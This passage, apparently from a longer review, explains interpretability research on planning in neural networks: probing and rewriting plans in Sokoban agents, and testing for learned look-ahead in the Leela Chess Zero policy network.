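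The form of the questions also causes trouble, because an either-or goal put into words reads like a probability exercise. A language model might solve it in writing, using a success rate it remembers from documentation, and then ignore that rate when it works on a real task. The investigator would have to let the model carry out the attempts and measure how often it succeeds, because the theorem's guarantee depends on success, not on sensible first answers.

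*From Word to World* (2025) trained language models to predict the next state in text-based environments and found that they could track the state over long interactions, though their reliability depended on the environment's complexity and how much of its behaviour the training covered. Because the training rewarded prediction directly, this result doesn't tell us whether a model trained to act makes such predictions before it chooses. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) argues that in current agents, the parts of a world model are usually scattered across prompts, network weights, stored documents, tools and controlling code. A world model recovered from such an agent's choices would describe the whole system, and its predictions might come from a tool rather than the language model.

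## Finding and testing an internal plan in Sokoban networks

An agent's choices between goals can show that it contains a world model, but not that it plans with the model. To find out, an investigator has to locate a plan inside the network and change it. Bush and colleagues developed a procedure for this and tried it on DRC(3,3), the Sokoban network that solves more levels when it has extra time before its first move. The procedure has three steps, which match their three conditions for planning:

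1. **Probe.** Choose concepts that a planner would need, and test whether simple probes can read them from the activations.
2. **Observe.** Decode the plan at successive moments, and check whether it develops and whether bad parts of it disappear.
3. **Intervene.** Write a different plan into the activations, and see whether the agent carries it out.

The network had trained for 250 million steps and solved 97.3% of new levels. Each layer's memory holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network runs through its layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

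### Choosing the concepts

A network could store a plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up", or as marks on a map. Bush and colleagues expected marks on a map, because what happens on a Sokoban square depends only on its neighbours and because the network's memory has the same layout as the board. They defined two concepts, each of which gives every square one of five labels (up, down, left, right or never):

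- **Agent direction:** the direction in which the agent will next enter the square.
- **Box direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Suppose the agent is on A1 of the small grid, with a box on B2 and the target on B4. It moves down to B1 and then right twice, which pushes the box onto the target. At the start, the agent direction is "down" for B1 and "right" for B2 and B3, and the box direction is "right" for B2 and B3. Every other label is "never". After the first push, the labels for B2 also change to "never", because neither the agent nor a box will cross that square again.

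The labels describe what this agent will do, whether or not that is a good solution. The researchers could therefore fill them in only after the agent had finished the level.

### Probing against a board-only baseline

A probe for one square takes the 32 numbers, g, that a layer holds for that square. For each label k, it has a list of 32 weights, w<sub>k</sub>, and computes the score w<sub>k</sub> · g by multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the products. It then picks the label with the highest score. With five labels, the probe has only 160 weights.

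The probe has to be this simple because a powerful enough one could work out the labels from the board by itself, and we would learn nothing about the network from its success. This is possible because Sokoban involves no chance and the trained network always makes the move it rates highest, so the starting board determines everything the agent will do. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the board instead of the activations.

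They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. They scored the probes by macro F1 instead of accuracy, because a probe that always answered "never" would be right about most squares. The F1 score for a label combines precision (how often the probe is right when it gives that label) and recall (the fraction of squares with that label that it finds). Macro F1 is the average of the five labels' F1 scores, and a perfect probe scores 1. The ranges below cover the network's three layers.

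| What the probe sees | Agent direction | Box direction |
|---|---|---|
| The board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| The board, three by three squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| The activations, one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| The activations, three by three squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat, because whether a box will cross a square can't be predicted from that square alone. A more informative test is to add the eight neighbouring squares, which doubles the baseline's score but raises the score from the activations much less. The network's activations at each square therefore already contain most of the information about that square's future.

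Bush and colleagues used the same method to test whether the network stores its next ten moves in order, as "action in one step", "action in two steps" and so on. These probes took a layer's entire memory as input and had 10,240 weights, yet they did only slightly better than the same probes given the board. The network therefore doesn't seem to store a list of moves, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read. The small advantage may come from the map, which shows the agent's paths but often doesn't show which one it will take first.

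### Watching the plan develop

Decoding the labels for the whole board produces a picture of arrows, which usually join into paths between boxes and targets. These paths grow over several ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several paths can grow in the same tick.

The second condition for planning requires the network to evaluate its plans, so the cases in which it drops a plan are the most interesting. In one level, the first decoded plan is to push a box through a short corridor to the nearest target. This would block the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, the plan changes to a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another level, the plan at first sends two boxes to the same target. One can't reach any other target, and after three ticks the plan begins to send the other box elsewhere.

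Bush and colleagues also changed some levels during play. In five examples they added a wall across the planned route, and each time the plan changed to go round it. In five others they removed a wall to open a shorter route. The network switched to the new route in three and kept the old one in two, perhaps because it treats some paths as finished and stops searching for a better one. The researchers designed these levels by hand as illustrations, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often the network replans.

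The researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. They then measured how well the plan decoded at each tick predicted what the agent later did. The macro F1 score rose over the 15 ticks for both concepts.

The decoded plan also helps explain why the network sometimes walks in circles before it touches a box. It tends to do this when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it circles. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used a separately trained DRC(3,3) to compare steps in these circles with steps at the same point in other episodes. On hard levels, their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 51% when a circle began, against 68% at comparable steps outside circles. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during a circle and by 0.60 otherwise, while the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step instead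 of 1.37.

A gradual rise in accuracy could come from any computation that takes time to settle, so Bush and colleagues designed a more specific test. The agent starts next to a box that it can push straight onto a target at the mouth of a corridor. If it does this, it can never reach a second box at the far end, so it has to push the first box out of the way instead. The number of extra steps that the network needed to solve at least half of these levels rose with the length of the corridor:

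| Length of corridor | Extra steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

This pattern alone might mean only that information takes time to travel along the corridor, but the decoded plans show what that information is. In examples with the longest corridor, the agent's planned path grows backwards from the far end. When the path reaches the corridor's mouth, the plan for the first box changes from pushing it onto the target to pushing it aside.

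### Writing in a different plan

The plan could still be a by-product that has no effect on the agent's moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues used the probes' own weights to change the plan. To write label k at a square, they added the weights for that label to the memory there:

g′ = g + w<sub>k</sub>

This raises the probe's score for label k by w<sub>k</sub> · w<sub>k</sub>, so the probe is more likely to predict that label. The higher score doesn't show whether the agent acts on the label.

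The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the shorter option. At every step, they wrote "never" on the squares of the short route. They also wrote the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had passed that square. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated it with random vectors of similar size.

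| Layer changed | Movement tests | Movement, random directions | Box tests | Box, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions did surprisingly well on average, but their success varied widely between sets, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points in the movement tests. Evidently, disturbing the activations along the short route can be enough to send the agent the other way. The first-layer box tests, with 56% success against 32% for random directions, are therefore the weakest of these results. The third-layer box tests are much more convincing.

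The researchers marked only one square of the long route, and the network filled in the rest. In the examples they show, the plan decoded after four steps follows the long route. This suggests the edit changed the plan, not just the next move. Part of the effect came from the "never" labels, which act rather like an imaginary wall. Without them, the interventions succeeded less often, especially in the movement tests.

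A further experiment provides evidence against the idea that the edits only damage the network. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels with a blockable corridor, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. They then wrote into its memory either that it would enter the corridor or that it would push the nearby box aside. These edits let the agent solve levels without extra time, which damage alone would be unlikely to do. On the second layer, the corridor edit worked well, while the box edit did no better than random directions. On the third layer, the box edit was much more successful than the corridor edit. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans before the third layer.

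### Probe quality and extra time during training

If the network uses the decoded plan to benefit from extra time, the plan and the benefit should appear together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. They trained new probes on each copy because the network's behaviour had changed, and the correct labels had changed with it. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each copy solved when given five extra steps.

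The two measures were strongly correlated. Copies whose plans the probes could barely read gained little from extra time, and the gain grew as the probes became more accurate. The gain was also correlated with how much each copy's plan improved over the 15 extra ticks. This supports the idea that the network uses extra time to plan, but many abilities improve together early in training, so the interventions are stronger evidence.

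### Reading the plan from single channels

The probes show where the plan is but not how the network builds it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the weights of the network from the 2024 study. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer holds for each square, viewed as a map of the board. With three layers, the network has 96 channels, and the researchers inspected all of them by hand:

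| Group | Channels | What high activations mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares where the agent will push a box in a certain direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares where the agent will move in a certain direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Planned movement in several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entities | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
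| Unlabelled | 21 | Nothing the researchers could identify |

The researchers call the 59 channels in the first three groups path channels. To test whether these carry the plan, they removed each channel's memory of the previous step and let the network recompute its value from the current board. This removes the stored information but keeps the channel's activations close to normal. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also did this to 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels therefore matter much more than an equal number of other channels for carrying information from one move to the next.

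Some path channels describe the next ten steps or so, while others describe later ones. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel and copies it into a short-term channel once the first box has crossed.

### How the kernels build a path

The network updates each channel with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square. A kernel can make an activation on one square raise or lower activations nearby, in the same channel or in another. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the kernels between path channels do five jobs, together with those that read the board:

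1. **Start.** Kernels that read the board mark a few squares next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. **Extend.** If the channel for pushes to the right is active at B2, a push from there would bring the box to B3. The forward kernel therefore activates B3 in the same channel. The backward kernel starts from the target. A box can arrive at B5 by a push to the right only if it was on B4, so the kernel activates B4, then B3. Weaker kernels connect channels for different directions and let a path turn.
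3. **Stop.** Walls, targets and boxes contribute negative values, which stop the path from running into or past them.
4. **Prune.** The extension kernels also pass negative values along a path. If one end runs into a wall, the negative value spreads back and weakens the steps that led there.
5. **Compete.** Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so the strongest soon silences the rest.

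The extension kernels contain part of a world model because they encode which square a box will reach after a push. The network learned this rule through model-free training.

One level shows how pruning works. A path growing backwards from the target reaches a fork and continues straight, because the kernels for straight lines are stronger than those for turns. It then turns a corner and runs into a wall. The negative activation from the wall travels back along the path and weakens the choice to go straight at the fork. The other branch takes over and eventually meets the path coming from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network didn't backtrack, and its plan went through the wall.

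They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at moments when a plan had collapsed next to a square with a negative value. Making the value positive prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The lower figure is expected, because negative values in short-term channels also come from competition between directions. To test this competition, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes to the target. Normally one route wins within a couple of steps, but both stayed active when the researchers removed the kernels through which the two directions suppress each other.

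The mechanism also explains why the network failed on large boards no matter how much extra time it had. The activations fade as a path gets longer, and on the largest boards the plan didn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the kernels that update the memory and got the network to solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards (including the outer walls). They give the factor as 1.4 in the paper's main text, but in their detailed account 1.2 solved the level, while 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop.

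As a simplified example of why the factor matters, suppose each square of a path has 0.8 times the activation of the square before it. After 15 squares, 0.8<sup>15</sup>, or about 4%, remains. If the kernels are 1.2 times as strong, each square keeps 0.96 of the activation and 54% remains. If they are 1.4 times as strong, each square has 1.12 times the activation of the one before, so the activation would grow along the path. The real network limits how large its activations can get, but a path that no longer fades would be hard to prune, which fits the loop.

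The detailed analysis covers one trained network. In four others they had trained separately, the researchers also found path channels, extension kernels and competition between directions, although their automatic method for labelling channels was less thorough than inspection by hand. All five networks have the same design and play the same game, so a network with a different design might well plan differently.

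### How probes mislead

Sokoban networks are unusually easy to probe, yet the studies contain examples of three errors that would be harder to notice elsewhere.

**The probe may compute the answer itself.** In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network assigns a value to each plan. A probe given a layer's activations for the whole board accounted for 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in the network's estimate of its future reward. However, the researchers think this probe was probably counting the squares that the agent would step on, a number that is contained in the direction marks and almost determines the reward. Probes given one square at a time accounted for only 41% to 79% of the variation, and nothing in their output looked like values for different plans.

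A small probe and a board-only baseline reduce this risk. Probing an untrained network of the same design would be another control, since even random layers can mix information from nearby squares in ways that help a probe.

**The information may be present but have little effect.** The 2024 study edited the activations at individual steps in hard levels to make a probe read a different direction, box or target, then checked whether the agent's next action matched. It used a more precise edit than Bush and colleagues'. For a probe with weights p and activations h, the edit was

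h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / (p · p)

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level α. For example, if p is (3, 4) and h is (1, 0), the score is 3. To raise it to 13, the edit adds 0.4 × (3, 4) to h, making h (2.2, 1.6).

| What the probe reads | F1 score | Agent complied, average | Agent complied, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
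| Agent directions | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case column counts a success if the agent followed at least one of the alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues added it because the network often didn't push a box to a place where it would get stuck. Even by this generous measure, the agent seldom followed the new agent directions, which the probe could read fairly well.

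This seems to contradict Bush and colleagues, who changed the same concept and succeeded in at least 90% of their movement tests. But they used simple levels in which the agent had to walk some distance before reaching a box, and they kept editing several squares over many steps. The 2024 study changed one square at a time, at any point in a difficult level. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that the agent-movement channels affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Direct edits to these channels raised the best-case figure from 20.7% to 53.2%, even with pushing steps included. A small effect may therefore mean that the network ignores the information, or that the researcher made an imprecise edit or chose the wrong moment.

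They also argue that the earlier probes were predictive but not causal, because they gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. This made little difference for box directions. Changing the channels directly succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% using the probe, and the margins of error overlap.

The layer where probes read a plan most accurately may not be the best layer for changing it. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(9,1), which has nine layers, and could read its box plans at layers 6 to 8. Their probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8, but their interventions in the box tests worked much better at layer 6. They suggest that the network alters its plan at layer 6 and only carries a copy of it in the later layers.

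A probe can find only the concepts an investigator chooses to look for. An investigator who had tried only "action in n steps" would have found almost nothing in DRC(3,3) and might have concluded that it had no plan. Bush and colleagues also assumed that a linear probe could read the plan square by square. These assumptions were reasonable for a network with a grid-shaped memory, but they will often be wrong for other networks. For a network that plays Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, Bush and colleagues suggest probing for the bricks it plans to remove with its next ten hits.

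Even a successful concept can omit part of the plan. The box-direction label records only the next push from each square, so it misses the second push when two boxes will cross the same square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected channels one by one and found long-term channels that store this second push.

### Search or a many-step heuristic

In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues say that a network causally represents a plan if it passes two tests. First, a simple model must be able to extract the plan from the network's activations. Second, when someone changes the activations, the agent's later actions must match the plan the model now extracts. DRC(3,3) passes both tests, at least for the movement of boxes.

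It is less clear whether the network searches, in their sense of choosing the best of several evaluated plans. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't, because they had found no plans that existed side by side, no values attached to plans and no match with a standard search algorithm.

The path-channel study weakens the first two reasons. When two routes are equally good, the activations represent both at once. Activation strength also works somewhat like a value, since targets raise it, walls lower it, and the network picks the path with the stronger activations.

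However, this strength is a poor measure of how good a plan is. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes for one box, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7. When both routes were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one because its activation was stronger where it reached the target. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one was two squares short, the network chose the shorter one. It usually takes the shorter of two routes because a short path joins up sooner, not because it compares their lengths.

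So the network doesn't search in the full sense. It generates parts of routes, removes those that run into obstacles and keeps the first good connection, but it doesn't rank complete plans by the reward they would bring. It applies the same simple rules at every square and every tick, which could be called a many-step heuristic, though textbook search algorithms also repeat simple rules. Whatever the process is called, its intermediate results represent possible pushes and where those pushes would lead, and a predicted collision can remove a route before the agent has moved. A heuristic that picks a good move from the current board alone has no such intermediate results. On this evidence, the network meets all three conditions for planning.

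The evidence that the network evaluates plans is strongest for walls and weaker for conflicts between boxes, where it comes mostly from Bush and colleagues' examples. The network doesn't always resolve such conflicts. The 2024 study describes a level in which the agent endlessly tries to put two boxes on the same target. The path-channel study also doesn't yet explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why a small, apparently irrelevant change to a level sometimes changes the plan.

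Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They point out that its internal preferences differ slightly from the training reward, because the reward penalised every step but the strength of a path doesn't reflect its length. The description fits if building and pruning routes counts as reasoning towards a goal. By a stricter definition, an optimiser must compare plans by how well they achieve the goal, and the network doesn't qualify because it would choose a 13-square route over a 7-square one if the longer route arrived with the stronger activation.

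## Testing for look-ahead in a chess network that answers in one pass

The Sokoban network builds its plan over many ticks, so researchers could watch the plan develop and change it partway through. The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, gives researchers much less to observe because it passes a position through its 15 layers only once before outputting a probability for each legal move. It carries no work over to the next move, so researchers can't test whether extra time helps. The engine normally uses this network to guide a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched the search off and asked whether the network looks ahead by itself. Even without search, a slightly smaller version has reached a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess, far above most amateurs.

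### Trained on the results of search

Good play is poor evidence of look-ahead here, because the network learned from a system that plans. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how Leela's search works. At every position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + cP × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

where Q is the average result found so far after the move, P is the probability that the network gave it, and c is a factor that grows slowly. The search therefore starts with moves the network favours and shifts its visits to those that turn out well. The network then learns to predict each move's share of the visits. If the search spent 600 of 800 visits on a knight move, the training target for that move is 75%.

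This is amortised planning, as when Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on Stockfish's estimates. A network could match such targets by looking ahead, or by recognising the kinds of position in which search tends to choose a certain move.

### Finding positions that call for look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues didn't expect Leela to look ahead in every position, since even people play many moves by feel. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line. They count each player's turn as one move, so move 1 is Leela's, move 2 is the opponent's reply and move 3 is Leela's next turn. To find puzzles that simple heuristics probably can't solve, they used a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

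- The weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of them at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one obvious reply.

This filtering left about 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Sacrifices like this are common in this set. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as Leela's first move, compared with 47% before filtering.

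Activation patching also needs a second version of each position. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece. They kept a candidate only if it cut Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10% while lowering the weak network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. Of these, they chose the one that changed the weak network's output least. Such a change would have little effect on shallow heuristics, so the experiment focuses on what Leela computes beyond them.

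### Tracing the third move

Leela holds 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Its final score for a move depends only on the numbers at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores later moves on the squares those moves involve. To test this, they patched in activations from the altered position, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell. For a move with probability p, the log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)).

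In layer 10, replacing the square where move 3 lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. As a demanding comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle from any of the other 61 squares, leaving out this square, the altered square and the landing square of move 1. These largest effects averaged only 0.55, enough to cut 50% to 37%.

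The square that matters most changes from layer to layer. In the knight puzzle, it is the altered square in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the last layers. Something must therefore carry information from h4, the square of the later move, to g6, the square of the earlier one.

Attention heads, the components that move information between squares, could do this. Each head has a table of 64 × 64, or 4,096, weights that determine how much each square receives from each other square. Leela has 360 heads, and when Jenner and colleagues patched them one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, this head's largest weight was the one that carries information from the landing square of move 3 to that of move 1. Zeroing this single weight lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to cut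 a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect, so general damage to the network is an unlikely explanation. But zeroing the single weight had a smaller effect in most puzzles, so this connection can be only part of the mechanism.

A planner also has to work out the consequences of a later move. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose weights follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. If move 3 puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could show which squares it would attack from there. The researchers blocked the information that the heads for the relevant piece carried from move 3's landing square to other squares, except the one the piece had come from. In 60% of the puzzles whose best line went beyond move 3, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information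 from a random square, had little effect. This is the study's best evidence that Leela predicts consequences, because the blocked connections concern what a piece would do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the landing square of move 3. It gives each square y the score

(U h<sub>y</sub>) · (V h<sub>1</sub>) + c

where h<sub>y</sub> and h<sub>1</sub> are the activations at y and at the landing square of move 1, U and V are learned matrices that reduce 768 numbers to 32, and c is a constant. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. This control matters more than it would have in Sokoban, because the chess probe has about 49,000 weights, far more than the Sokoban probes.

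The researchers couldn't use the probe to rewrite Leela's plan. In the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that subtracting the probe's direction often harmed Leela's play, but so did random changes. The team also had no case where adding a direction made Leela choose a different move. The evidence is therefore weaker than in Sokoban, where Bush and colleagues wrote a plan into the agent's memory and the agent carried it out.

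### Patterns that span several moves

A critic of the study argues that all these results fit a network that has learned multi-move patterns. Such a pattern might combine a knight sacrifice on g6 with a rook that can reach h4. If the network used this pattern, h4 would be important and information would have to travel from h4 to g6. The critic expects a real algorithm to work in unfamiliar positions, whereas a network would need many examples to learn each pattern.

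The critic looked for this difference by testing Leela on 1,895 composed chess problems, artificial positions designed to be hard to guess, each with only one winning move. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. People find long mates harder than short ones because they have more to calculate, but Leela solved the longer mates more often. It estimated White's chance of winning at about 40% for the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% for those it missed. Leela therefore often found the winning move without rating the position as won.

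These results are evidence against the idea that Leela regularly calculates a mate to the end, but weaker evidence against look-ahead over a few moves. Composers like surprising first moves, and the critic suggests that short problems have more of them, so something other than the length of the mate may have made these problems hard. The test also scored only the first move and included problems in which that move looks natural for unrelated reasons. Jenner and colleagues used a weak network to remove such cases.

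Mates from ordinary games show the opposite trend. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tested BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network, and required every move of the solution to be correct. Longer mates give the network more chances to make a mistake, so the last column of the table shows each result divided by the one above it. This is a rough estimate of accuracy on the first move alone, assuming that the position after it is as hard as a typical shorter mate.

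| Length of mate | Whole solution correct | Estimated accuracy on first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The decline in accuracy with length doesn't settle whether the network looks ahead. Limited look-ahead would produce it, but a network that relied on patterns might show it too, because longer patterns have more details that must be right and probably appear less often in training.

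Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles by the outputs of two networks, without looking at the activations they later patched, so the selection doesn't by itself explain why the landing square of move 3 stands out. But the selected puzzles make up 2.5% of the original set, which limits how far the findings extend, and the study doesn't establish how much of Leela's strength in ordinary games comes from look-ahead. Jenner also told Filan that some of the selected puzzles showed no effect.

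Pattern recognition and look-ahead can also overlap. If the pattern Leela recognises includes the rook's arrival on h4, and removing that information changes its first move, then Leela is looking ahead, however it learned to do so. The main disagreement is over how general the mechanism is. The piece-movement heads suggest it is fairly general, because the same heads can follow a rook from any square. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) provides indirect support from a different network with 270 million parameters. That network consistently chose legal moves in situations very unlike its training data and found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. As with Ruoss and colleagues' network, these results rule out mere recall but not flexible heuristics.

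### Five and seven moves ahead

A general mechanism should work the same way for later moves. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* by extending the experiments to moves 5 and 7. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, because Jenner and colleagues had found weaker effects when moves 1 and 2 land on different squares. The table shows, for each later move by Leela, how the effect of patching that move's landing square depends on the two moves before it.

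| Leela's move, the reply and Leela's next move | Effect of patching the last landing square |
|---|---|
| The reply lands on the same square as Leela's move, and the next move lands elsewhere | Strong |
| All three land on different squares | Moderate |
| The next move lands on the same square as the reply | Weak |

The order was the same for moves 3 and 5 and held partly for move 7. Head L12H12 also carried information directly from the landing square of move 5 to that of move 1 in some groups of puzzles. Leela therefore seems to reuse some of the same mechanisms for moves at different distances, which we wouldn't expect if it had learned a separate pattern for each combination.

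But the table also shows how specialised the mechanism is. The square of a recapture hardly mattered in these tests, although a player who calculates has to consider a recapture as carefully as a move to an empty part of the board. L12H12 was more active in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in puzzles that don't. This looks more like a set of reusable routines for common tactical situations than a single procedure that can follow any line. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't definitively separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

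The evidence is weaker for moves further ahead. In the 2,200 seven-move puzzles, patching the landing square of move 7 had a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz places move 7 near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. It is Leela's fourth move, counting the one it is about to play, because the opponent makes three of the seven.

Probes could read the landing squares of the opponent's moves (moves 2 and 4), but patching those squares had no significant direct effect when they differed from the landing squares of Leela's own moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's reply may have been too obvious in their puzzles to matter, or that hiding the best reply doesn't make Leela's first move any worse. Either explanation is possible, but a network that evaluates a line should depend on the reply somewhere, and these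 experiments don't show where.

### Comparing alternative lines

Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of moves in each puzzle and left open whether Leela compares several. Cruz looked for 3-move puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and assigned a high probability to one continuation of each. Cruz also required the first and third moves of the two lines to land on four different squares, so that the lines could be told apart. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles met all the requirements, and the groups with published results contain between 36 and 111 puzzles.

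Patching the landing square of the alternative's first move made Leela more likely to choose the main move. This is unsurprising, because the network reads its score for the alternative from that square. Patching the square of the alternative's third move often had the same effect, which is more informative because it suggests that later moves in both lines influence the choice.

That doesn't require the network to compare the lines internally. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1, so lowering the score of one move raises the probability of the others. Suppose Leela gives two moves 50% each, and patching halves the odds of the second against the first. The first move rises to 67%, even if the network scored it without using any information about the second. L12H12 does appear to handle the two lines largely independently.

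*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation in BT4. The researchers broke the network's computation into many small features and identified the 100 that most affected each of its two highest-scoring moves. On average, 7% of the features in the two sets combined appeared in both. When BT4 scored one move clearly above the other, the overlap was under 2%. The computations for different candidate moves are thus largely separate, and seem to interact mainly when the network turns the moves' scores into probabilities. Whether this counts as comparing plans depends on whether the scores reflect predicted consequences.

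Leela's estimate of its chance of winning provides a better test, because it isn't a fixed total divided between moves. In the interview with Filan, Jenner described a trial on a few puzzles with two ways to begin a mating attack. The estimate stayed high when the researchers disrupted one of them inside the network, but disrupting both lowered it by more than the sum of the two separate effects. A network that takes the better of two options would behave like this. The team never developed the trial into a full experiment, because such puzzles are hard to find automatically.

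### Solutions that the last layers override

Leela may find the right move by looking ahead and still play another. Sandmann and colleagues found this by reading a choice of move from each layer. They removed the contributions of all later layers and passed the rest to the part of the network that produces the final probabilities. Players based on deeper layers are stronger, with most of the improvement in the late layers. In a tournament, the player based on layer 11 was rated 1117, while those based on the last three layers were rated 1356, 1670 and 2268.

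However, Leela's final output is wrong on some puzzles that a middle layer solves. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They applied filters like those of Jenner and colleagues and also required Leela to find the rest of the solution after it was given the first move. This gave 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and roughly half of those are mates in two.

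Look-ahead might have failed in these positions, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on them. The landing square of move 3 again had an unusually large effect. A probe could identify that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Cutting the connection in L12H12 from move 3 to move 1 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In some cases, patching showed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. Cutting the same connection removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of those cases. There, look-ahead had helped to find a solution that the network then didn't play.

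In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the final step of the last layer. The correct moves were mostly checks and captures, and 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. In 68.3% of cases, Leela replaced the correct move with a quiet one.

To find out whether a preference for safe play was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues used features from an older version of Stockfish that score things such as the safety of the king or the opponent's threats. For each layer, they calculated how much its choice of moves would change such a score on average:

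preference = Σ (probability of move) × (score after move − score before move)

If a layer gives 70% probability to a move that makes the king safer by 10 points and 30% to one that makes it less safe by 20, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1. The late layers had a stronger preference than the earlier ones for protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

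The researchers then steered the network the other way. Using ordinary positions, they calculated the direction in the activations that most increases the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and subtracted it in the second-to-last layer. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. Using random directions instead had a much smaller effect.

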